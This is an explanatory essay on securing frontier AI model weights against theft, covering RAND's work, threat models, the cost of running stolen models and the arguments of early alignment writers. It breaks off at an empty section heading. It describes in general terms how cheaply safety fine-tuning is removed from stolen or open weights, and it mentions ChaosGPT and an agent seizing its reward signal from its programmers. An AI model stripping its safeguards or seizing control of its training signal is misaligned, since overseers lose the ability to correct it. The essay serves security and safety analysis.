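# How Information Security Professionals Made Protecting AI Model Weights a Safety Priority

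## What model weights are and how they can be lost

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, usually keep the weights in files on servers they control. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the owner's filters, monitoring or permission. People working in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, gave this possibility little attention before about 2019. They now consider weight theft among their main practical problems, and people who came to the field from cybersecurity and intelligence work made much of the case for treating it as one. Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights that Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote for RAND, a nonprofit American research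 organisation.

### What the file contains

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds one more learned number b (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training usually starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the developer freezes them. Running the finished model, called inference, reads the weights without changing them. RAND, like most people in the field, counts a model's biases among its weights.

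A model consists of its weights and its architecture, the plan that sets how many layers it has, how wide they are and what feeds into what. The weights are useless without the architecture. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav described the weights as "really just a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them.

*Kimi K3*, an openly published model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the technical term for weights and biases), according to its model card, the data sheet for the release. Moonshot stores them at about four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the weblog entry *27th July 2026* (Willison, 2026), presumably because it includes scaling factors and some parts in a more precise format. At two bytes per weight, also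 a common choice, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes. The 1.56-terabyte download fits on a portable disk, and a one-gigabit office line could carry it out of the building in about three and a half hours.

Outsiders can only guess how large the closed models are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. RAND assumed that model weights take up terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. It thought this size helped defenders, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice and block than a transfer of a few pages.

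### What a thief needs to run it

By RAND's count, someone who holds the weights needs only two more things: hardware for inference, and the architecture.

The hardware has to hold the entire file in fast memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the next token may use different ones, so all 2.8 trillion have to be loaded. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, lists eight current Nvidia or AMD processors as the easiest setup. Older chips also work. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, ran the model on 32 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at a total of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Northflank (2026), another hosting company, reported before the release that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, but that advice is for companies serving many customers,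 which a thief may not need to do.

The architecture is the weaker barrier. Kimi K3's model card summarizes its architecture in about twenty lines, including its 93 layers and its 896 blocks, 16 of which work on each token. The working code is longer, but an engineer can remember the essentials. RAND points out that many people inside a company have to know the architecture to do their jobs, and that a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Weight files commonly list the name and dimensions of every array of numbers they contain, which makes that inference much easier.

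### The cost of training and the cost of running

RAND, citing the 2024 AI Index, puts the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, it says running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (RAND converts this to "$0.0065 per word" but must mean per thousand words, since three words make about four tokens.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

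Those training figures are now out of date, and they were rough estimates to begin with. The AI Index priced the processors at cloud rental rates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared that method with one based on the cost of owning the hardware and found that rental rates give estimates about twice as high on average. The higher estimates are probably too high, since most developers own their processors or rent them on private terms.

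A larger error runs the other way, because the figures cover only the final training run and leave out the research that came before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Salaries were an additional cost. Nevo made the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, saying that direct access to the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and in practice a lot more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

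Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI systems, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a more recent model, cost $490 million. The group multiplied 246 million processor-hours by a rental price of about two dollars an hour, and it based the number of hours on public statements by xAI that it calls vague. In 2024 Epoch AI had projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. That may still happen, but the most expensive known run had cost only hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts these costs using Epoch AI's data, which cover only some models.

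Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of Kimi K3's output, or one and a half cents per thousand. That price, which includes whatever margin the company takes, is three times RAND's figure. The difference hardly affects the argument, because a thief paying that rate would still spend only cents per thousand tokens to use a model that cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

### Copies, imitations and leaked methods

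In security, exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. A thief who exfiltrates a model's weights has the model itself, with every ability it had on the owner's servers. But a company can lose much of its lead even if no one copies the weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Most frontier companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's answer while the weights stay with the company. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released in this way. A rival can send millions of questions through the API and train its own model on the questions and answers. This requires no break-in, though it may breach the terms of service. The rival ends up with an imitation of the original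 model. It needs a model of its own to start from, has to pay for the training, and gets only the abilities that the answers display. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. It is unclear how much such campaigns yield. Quartz observed that American companies have not published evidence of how much recent Chinese progress comes from distillation.

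Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, can leak too. They are found in code, documents and people's heads. If about nine tenths of research computing goes into finding out what works, as the OpenAI figures above suggest, a competitor who learns what works can skip much of that computing. Denain and Wu list several ways these insights can leak, including publications, rumours, studying a released model's behaviour, and simply knowing that something is possible.

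Denain and Wu also looked for evidence of this in company accounts. A follower that learns from the leaders should use a larger share of its computing for final runs, because it has less to find out. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI, which fits that prediction. But the share at Z.ai, another Chinese follower, was 12.3 percent, which barely supports it. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo family of models, although Denain and Wu consider this a lower bound. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

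A defence against one of these losses may do nothing about the others. Guarding the file perfectly does not stop distillation, which uses outputs the company sells, and API limits do not stop an engineer from taking a job elsewhere. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they combine everything that went into the model (computing, data, methods) and partly because they are its easiest part to defend. The file is huge, and most of the people and programs that use it don't need to read all of it freely. Training data are harder to protect because they often come from public sources that anyone can collect from.

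None of this applies to a model whose developer has chosen to release its weights. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was available only as a service. Ten days later, the company put the weights online for anyone to download. RAND argues that securing particular copies has no value after an open release, and that the risks should be weighed before the decision because the copies cannot be recalled. Leaked copies cannot be recalled either, though the developer did not choose to release them. Developers can also release weights without revealing their methods. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

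### The language of security

Everything so far concerns confidentiality, which means keeping information secret. Integrity means protecting it from tampering. Photographing a patient's medical file breaches its confidentiality, while changing the blood type in it breaches its integrity. With weights, tampering could mean altering the numbers so that the model gives wrong or harmful answers. The two need different safeguards. Checking a file's digital fingerprint will reveal that somebody has changed it, but copying doesn't change the file, so the owner may never find out about a theft. RAND left integrity outside the scope of its report. Integrity still matters after an open release, when secrecy no longer does, because users want to know that the file they downloaded is the one the developer published.

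Defenders decide what to protect against using a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Anyone who buys a bicycle lock has a rough threat model. They expect the lock to stop a passer-by with bolt cutters, but perhaps not a gang with a van and power tools. An attack vector is a distinct way to get closer to the protected thing. A house's attack vectors include the front door, an open window and the spare key at the neighbour's. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that RAND lists 38 attack vectors for model weights, in nine categories.

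Some of these vectors use a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A zero-day exposes careful users as much as careless ones, like a defect in a popular door lock that burglars discover before the manufacturer does. Other vectors go through people. Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage what they can reach, willingly or under pressure. An employee might sell the weights, for example, or hand them over because someone has threatened her family.

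A state actor is a government agency, or a group working for one, that carries out espionage or cyber operations. For example, an intelligence service might read a foreign manufacturer's email to steal its designs. RAND says that discussions of commercial companies often leave high-priority state operations out of the threat model. RAND thinks they should be included, and its five security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

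### Who took part

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, entered the field first, along with the philanthropic funders who paid for much of their work. Security practitioners, who work or have worked in cybersecurity, counterintelligence or intelligence, mostly arrived later. The AI companies hold the weights, and several have published frontier safety policies, which set required safeguards, including security, according to their models' capabilities. Governments might steal weights or help protect them. By 2024 these groups were all talking to one another. In its acknowledgments, RAND thanked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton and the White House cyber adviser Anne Neuberger. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, six were government specialists in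 information security, six came from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. Eight more ran or worked in security at frontier AI companies, and the other ten were senior staff at such companies or independent experts who had once worked at one.

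## Why theft of weights is counted as a safety risk

Two forum posts set out why the theft of an advanced AI model might hurt everyone, not only the model's owner. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) wrote *Information security careers for GCR reduction* for readers choosing a career. Both worked on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Ladish and Heim (2022) followed up with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Jeffrey Ladish was then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance. Both posts are mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, but much of the reasoning applies to any model with dangerous abilities.

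### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two posts argue roughly as follows:

1. Leading AI projects will attract capable attackers, including states, and some attacks will succeed unless skilled defenders stop them.
2. A successful theft puts the model in the hands of someone malicious, or at least less careful than its developer, who may then be the first to use it.
3. Fear of theft shortens the time a leading developer will spend on testing, because a thief might take the model while the tests are still running.
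4. Good security therefore buys time for safety work.

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that even a project too far ahead to worry about its rivals will probably invest more in extensive testing if its leaders are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. They described the overall picture as a common view among people who had studied AI strategy for several years. The beliefs of a small community in 2019 are only weak evidence that the view was right.

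The claim that attackers will come has the best evidence. Ladish and Heim cite Muehlhauser's list of breaches, in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, added the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion by his account. The attackers got in through less secure contractors and moved on to better defended ones. AI companies have a similar weakness. Ladish and Heim point out that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel the models run on also contains more than 20 million lines of code that might hide a flaw.

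In 2022, Ladish and Heim predicted that states would want AI models for their military uses and commercial value, and because intelligence agencies could read as easily as anyone else that AGI might be strategically decisive. They stressed that states act on their perception of AI, so a state might leave the companies alone because it thinks AGI is far off, or attack for very little gain because it overrates the technology. Their forecast looks more likely to be right now. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, those jumps prompted international warnings. Intelligence services almost certainly noticed them too.

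The case for counting theft as a safety risk assumes that the thief will be less careful with the model than its owner. Ladish defends this as a selection effect, arguing that an actor under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow the owner's safety plans once it has the file. This is plausible for criminals and for a government that believes it is losing a race. It is less obvious for an intelligence service that wants to hide the theft and so has reason to use the model sparingly and keep it locked up. The assumption also depends on the owner being careful in the first place.

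The link between theft and shorter testing is a prediction about how executives behave, and neither post gives a case of it happening. Commercial competition would also shorten tests, even if no weights could be stolen. The conclusion that security gives a developer more time for safety work also assumes that the developer would use the time that way. It could also use a secure lead to win customers or train a bigger model.

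### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes training a model today and plans three months of safety testing before release, while its nearest rival needs six more months to train an equally capable model. Suppose too that a rival who steals the weights can run them immediately and does no testing, and that the theft doesn't otherwise change how fast anyone works. Immediate use is a simplification, because a real thief would need some time to set up hardware and software.

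| Case | When the rival has the model | Testing done by then | Developer's lead at its planned release in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Month 6 | All three months | Three months |
| Theft after the tests | Month 3 | All three months | None |
| Theft on day one | Day one | None | None; the rival has had the model for three months |

Without a theft, the developer could double its testing and still release no later than its rival. After a theft on day one, the rival can deploy the stolen model untested, three months before the developer's planned release. If the developer finds out, it can keep up only by skipping its own tests.

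A theft after the tests also ends the developer's lead. But by then the developer knows what the model can do and has had three months to fix problems, warn governments and help the people who would have to defend against misuse. The testing limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the rival can still misuse its copy.

The developer doesn't know whether or when a theft will happen. Suppose it puts the chance at 10 percent a month. The chance of completing three months of testing without a theft is then 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and for six months it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If better security cuts the monthly risk to 2 percent, the three-month figure rises to 94 percent. Managers who will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of theft during testing could test for one month at the 10 percent monthly risk and for five months at the 2 percent risk, so better security could give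 them more time to test. These percentages are invented, and real risks would vary from month to month.

### Why safeguards do not survive theft

Theft is dangerous by itself if a model can help someone do serious harm and a thief can switch off the safeguards that prevent this. This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about races or testing schedules. RAND's Sella Nevo told 80,000 Hours that this kind of abuse worries him most. He mentioned ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built on GPT-4 within a month of the model's launch and told to destroy humanity. It used ordinary access rather than stolen weights and didn't get far, but it shows that some people will try to use a model to do serious harm.

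When weights are stolen, the company's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers, but other safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a relatively small set of examples. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to comply with those requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that mostly remain underneath. If that is right, a model trained to refuse harmful requests still has most of the abilities needed to carry them out.

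Ladish's next organisation, Palisade Research, which studies how people might misuse AI, gave an early demonstration of how cheaply safety fine-tuning could be removed. Ladish reported that his group spent a few hundred dollars removing it from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published in 2023. They called the result BadLlama. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on how to grade access to AI, cites a computing cost of less than $200 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Llama 2 wasn't very capable even then, so BadLlama mattered as a warning about later models.

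Those later models do not seem much harder to change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 UK AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes. In July 2026, UK AISI published tests of the hacking ability of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers could get past the refusal by trying a few more times.

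Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand this, which they call tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues proposed leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker would have nothing to revive, and claimed that the resulting safeguards resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the claim. Its experiments reproduced the same apparent resistance with little effort in a model trained on unfiltered data, by changing only the model's parameterization, the way its weights express what it computes. This suggests that filtering may have contributed little or nothing to the resistance. The criticism is only a few months old, and someone may yet answer it.

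Unlearning, a method that tries to delete dangerous knowledge after training, has not done better. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading versions. Even real deletion may not be enough, because a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. Some researchers hope for safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-size model.

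Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose developers published the weights. It should also apply to a stolen closed model, since the thief has the same file and the same tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Someone who breaks into an AI company to steal a model is probably one of those actors. The report also warns that attackers can use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A stolen copy would presumably be even more useful for this, because it is the same model that the company's customers are using.

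A model without safeguards is only as dangerous as its abilities allow. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for misuse, as an attacker might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even with the company's own training technology, the copy did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber, the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for extra safeguards. Stealing that model before its release would have done little harm. This was one developer's test of one model, though, and such tests are rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported one.

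### What a theft adds to what spreads anyway

Espionage seems to matter more for weights than for algorithmic insights, which spread easily without it. One reader of the 2022 post agreed that states are extremely hard to keep out but doubted that this mattered much, because so little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. That seems right for insights, but a rival who gets them from a paper, or by hiring the person who wrote it, still has to find the computing power and spend months training a model. The weights of a closed model aren't published, and an employee who changes jobs can't memorize them. In the worked example, published research might cut the six-month lead to five months, while a theft on day one cuts it to zero.

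Open-weight models pose a more serious problem for the security argument. If anyone can soon download an equally capable model, guarding the original achieves little in the long run. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day since the start of the year, it checked when closed models had matched the best available open-weight model on an index combining many benchmarks. The average lag was four months.

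That number depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on a forum, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faulty hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks.

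For hacking, the ability that matters most here, the lag looks somewhat longer than four months. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Half a year seems a reasonable working figure, though it could change. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

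UK AISI regards the half-year gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This time is useful because open models are already capable enough to cause harm. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. If a thief steals a more capable model on day one, defenders lose their preparation time.

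The published lag also leaves out part of a thief's head start, because Epoch AI counts from the day a closed model is released, and the developer already has the weights while it tests the model before release. If testing took three months and the lag was four, somebody who stole the weights the day training ended would have the model for about seven months before a free equivalent appeared.

Nevo made a related point when 80,000 Hours asked whether stolen weights soon go out of date. He said this is relevant to economic competition between countries, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He said it hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its owner has built a better one.

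The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest when a model has a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, during the months when defenders are still preparing. It is weak for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which did no better, or barely better, than an existing open model on most of OpenAI's biology tests. It also can't justify keeping an ability secret for years if other developers will publish it anyway.

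### Whether anyone can keep a state out

A second group of critics agrees that theft would be harmful but doubts that security measures can prevent it. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, thought that keeping states out was probably impossible without another state's help. He noted that even the NSA and the CIA have never fully solved the problem of moles. At least one security veteran has gone further in online discussion, arguing that no measures will protect a file in daily use for two years against a top-priority state operation. He would rather put the effort into limiting the damage afterwards.

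Ladish said in 2024 that advanced states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive, so they have to choose their targets. A zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop, and using it risks exposing it, after which the vendor fixes the flaw and the attacker has to find another. Nevo warned 80,000 Hours against being "overly fatalistic". In his view, perfect security doesn't exist, but better security reduces both the number of organisations that could succeed and their chances of doing so.

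The worked example shows why this reply is persuasive even when the attackers are the best in the world. A defence that fails after three months has still protected the model for the whole testing period. Delay therefore has some safety value, whereas a company that cares only about its trade secrets may see little difference between losing them in March and losing them in June. How long a company can hold out against one of the most capable states is an engineering question, and RAND's highest security level is an attempt to answer it.

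### Openness and the concentration of power

Companies disagree about openness, and their positions roughly match their businesses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face (which hosts open models) as favouring open ones. Some arguments for openness are about safety. UK AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its network in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics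 in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that closed models are not as well protected as the case for restricting weights implies. Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too, in one case for less than 20 cents. MAIAM replies that the problem is far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The point about cost looks doubtful given the 20-cent case. The point about irreversibility is much stronger, because a company can inspect what its customers are doing, close an account or withdraw the service, but has none of these options against a thief.

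Most of these arguments are about whether a developer should choose to publish its weights, and they don't justify guarding the weights badly. A thief who keeps the weights private does nothing for outside researchers, and a company can give those researchers controlled access without letting anyone copy the file. In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks. Someone can agree with that and still want every developer to be able to keep its weights secret until it has decided whether to publish them.

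Concentration of power is a harder objection to answer. Every additional company with frontier weights is another target, and attackers may need to breach only the least secure one, so there is a security case for having fewer such companies. Ladish thinks that protection against the most capable states will need heavy government involvement and sees a strong case for centralisation, but he is also "quite worried" about a government gaining exclusive control of so powerful a technology. He proposes a partnership between government and companies, with some system to hold the government accountable, though he admits he has no clear plan for it. Theft would not solve the problem either, since the most likely beneficiary is another powerful state. Still, anyone who fears misuse of advanced AI but is equally afraid of a monopoly on it has reason to ask what else a security programme would centralise.

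### Security and racing

Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that weak security makes AI races worse. But another reader of the 2022 post wondered whether the risk of theft was one reason companies had not yet paid for billion-dollar training runs. If so, better security would make such runs a better investment and speed up the race. Someone replied that film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that anyone can copy, so the risk of theft may never have been a strong deterrent.

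Security also costs money and slows people down. Ladish guessed that full protection against the most capable states might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he worried that companies that paid for it would fall behind those that didn't. In the worked example, a developer that loses three months of its six-month lead to security measures has barely enough time left for its tests, even if nobody steals anything. The benefit of security then depends on whether the developer's rivals have to meet the same standard, which is one reason Ladish wanted governments involved.

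No one knows which effect is larger, because the arguments on both sides are plausible stories about incentives. The answer may also depend on what kind of security people build. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that cryptography could let AI projects prove things to one another, such as how they are using their computing power, without revealing their secrets. A rival that can check such claims has less reason to assume the worst about work it can't see.

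## Why early alignment researchers did little about laboratory security

Early alignment researchers did think about theft. The worry had appeared in print by 2014, and in 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser called it a common view among people who studied AI strategy. Evidence that anyone acted on it is much harder to find. Some of the work may have been private, since organisations have good reason not to describe their defences, so the public record may make the neglect look somewhat worse than it was.

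### Theft in the early texts

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of highly capable AI to a wide readership. In the fifth chapter, Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He wrote that a powerful state might try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy a project it could not acquire.

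Bostrom also looked at six technology races between the superpowers, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile. The follower was between one and 60 months behind, and in many cases espionage and published information helped it catch up. Leads of that size matter a great deal in his AI scenarios. In one, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start then finishes three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement stage, and Bostrom thought this would let it disable its competitors for good. By the same logic, a rival that stole a copy of the leader's AI in month nine would have wiped out the lead.

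But Bostrom also observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody expected superintelligence soon. A reader of those pages could conclude that laboratories needed to be secured, but not urgently.

Two years later, Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined what happens when developers share their code and ideas freely. He argued that sharing narrows the gap between competitors, so a leader that needs six months to build and test controls may have to give up its lead to do so. Zabel and Muehlhauser later made nearly the same argument about theft. Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser and the founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion, so the reasoning had reached people who ran a leading laboratory.

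In a 2017 strategy summary, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, worked backwards from a good long-run future to the research it could do at the time. One step required the leading AI project to be "operationally adequate", and the first condition on the list was strong opsec (operational security), the habits that keep an organisation's secrets from its adversaries. MIRI added that it did not believe any existing project met all the conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a longer document on those conditions the same year, but it came out only in May 2022, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with.

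MIRI chose to work on a different step on the list from opsec. Its research aimed to steer the field towards AI designs that people can understand and align.

Among the period's other well-known texts, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was about people using AI to do harm, though it also recommended computer security practices such as red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. Later that year, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, but withholding research from publication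 does not by itself protect it from theft.

### The security mindset

Alignment researchers in these years borrowed a way of thinking from the security profession, but they used it for a purpose other than laboratory security. The forum post *Security Mindset* reproduces a passage in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says that good security professionals can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift. When Schneier heard of SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

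Yudkowsky took up the idea in two fictional dialogues that his institute, MIRI, published in November 2017. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, starts with a calculation about a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer did not intend, a random input has a chance of about 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of being one of them. At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But somebody who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input in an afternoon. Testing that would be more than sufficient against accidents is therefore little evidence that the program can withstand deliberate attacks.

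Yudkowsky then uses a password file to distinguish two ways of responding. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the file, and hides or encrypts it. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and the attacker can look for it. A programmer with the security mindset distrusts the assumption that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that doesn't depend on it. The computer can instead store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file finds no passwords to log in with. The programmer still protects the file as a second line of defence, in case someone breaks the hash.

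Yudkowsky drew a lesson about AI design. Someone had told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very far while running unattended overnight. He replied that the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer has checked what happened, so that nobody has to guess. It should also use a new ability only after an operator has approved it, so that safety does not depend on the operator noticing a bad one in time.

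Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, puts the comparison in terms of logic. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up:

there is a design D such that D works.

A security engineer needs a design that survives everything an opponent can think of:

there is a design D such that, for every attack A, D withstands A.

The second is harder to satisfy and to check, since surviving every attack so far doesn't prove that the next one will fail. AI safety resembles the second because a powerful AI searches through possible actions for the one that scores best by its own goal. The entry's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined programmers training the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control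 of the signal from them, which would involve no outside attacker.

The password example could have served as advice to laboratories, because a company that stores its weights in a file also assumes that nobody unauthorised can read it. Yudkowsky's favourite remedy, checking passwords without storing them, wouldn't work for weights because a computer needs the actual weights to run the model. Protecting them would have needed different ideas and people to work on those ideas.

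Ladish and Heim's 2022 post discusses protecting AI systems from intruders separately from using the security mindset in alignment. As an example of failing to apply the mindset, they describe a developer who worries that a code-writing model might be dangerous, puts it in a Docker container (a common way to isolate a program) and considers the problem solved. A developer could avoid that mistake and still leave the model's weights on an engineer's laptop.

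The comparison with security has critics. Some readers doubted that the security mindset differs in kind from ordinary paranoia. In the forum discussion *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one writer argued that a tool for detecting dangerous optimisation inside an AI needs to be very reliable, but that it faces no strong adversary until after a random failure has produced one. If that is right, alignment researchers applied the security mindset to AI design, where it fits less well than it does for an AI company's network, which has an adversary from the first day in any spy who wants the weights.

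### Candidate explanations

#### The AI as the adversary

This explanation comes closest to what participants said. Asked whether his grim outlook was due to technical or social difficulties, Yudkowsky answered that it was technical. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, published in 2021, he said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later. For someone who believes this, securing a laboratory gains a few months that nobody knows how to use. The inference that this belief kept people away from security work is strong for MIRI but weaker for Bostrom. In 2016 he named two paramount problems, how to control advanced AI and how to ensure that whoever holds it uses it for the common good, and theft clearly affects the second.

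#### Cheap weights

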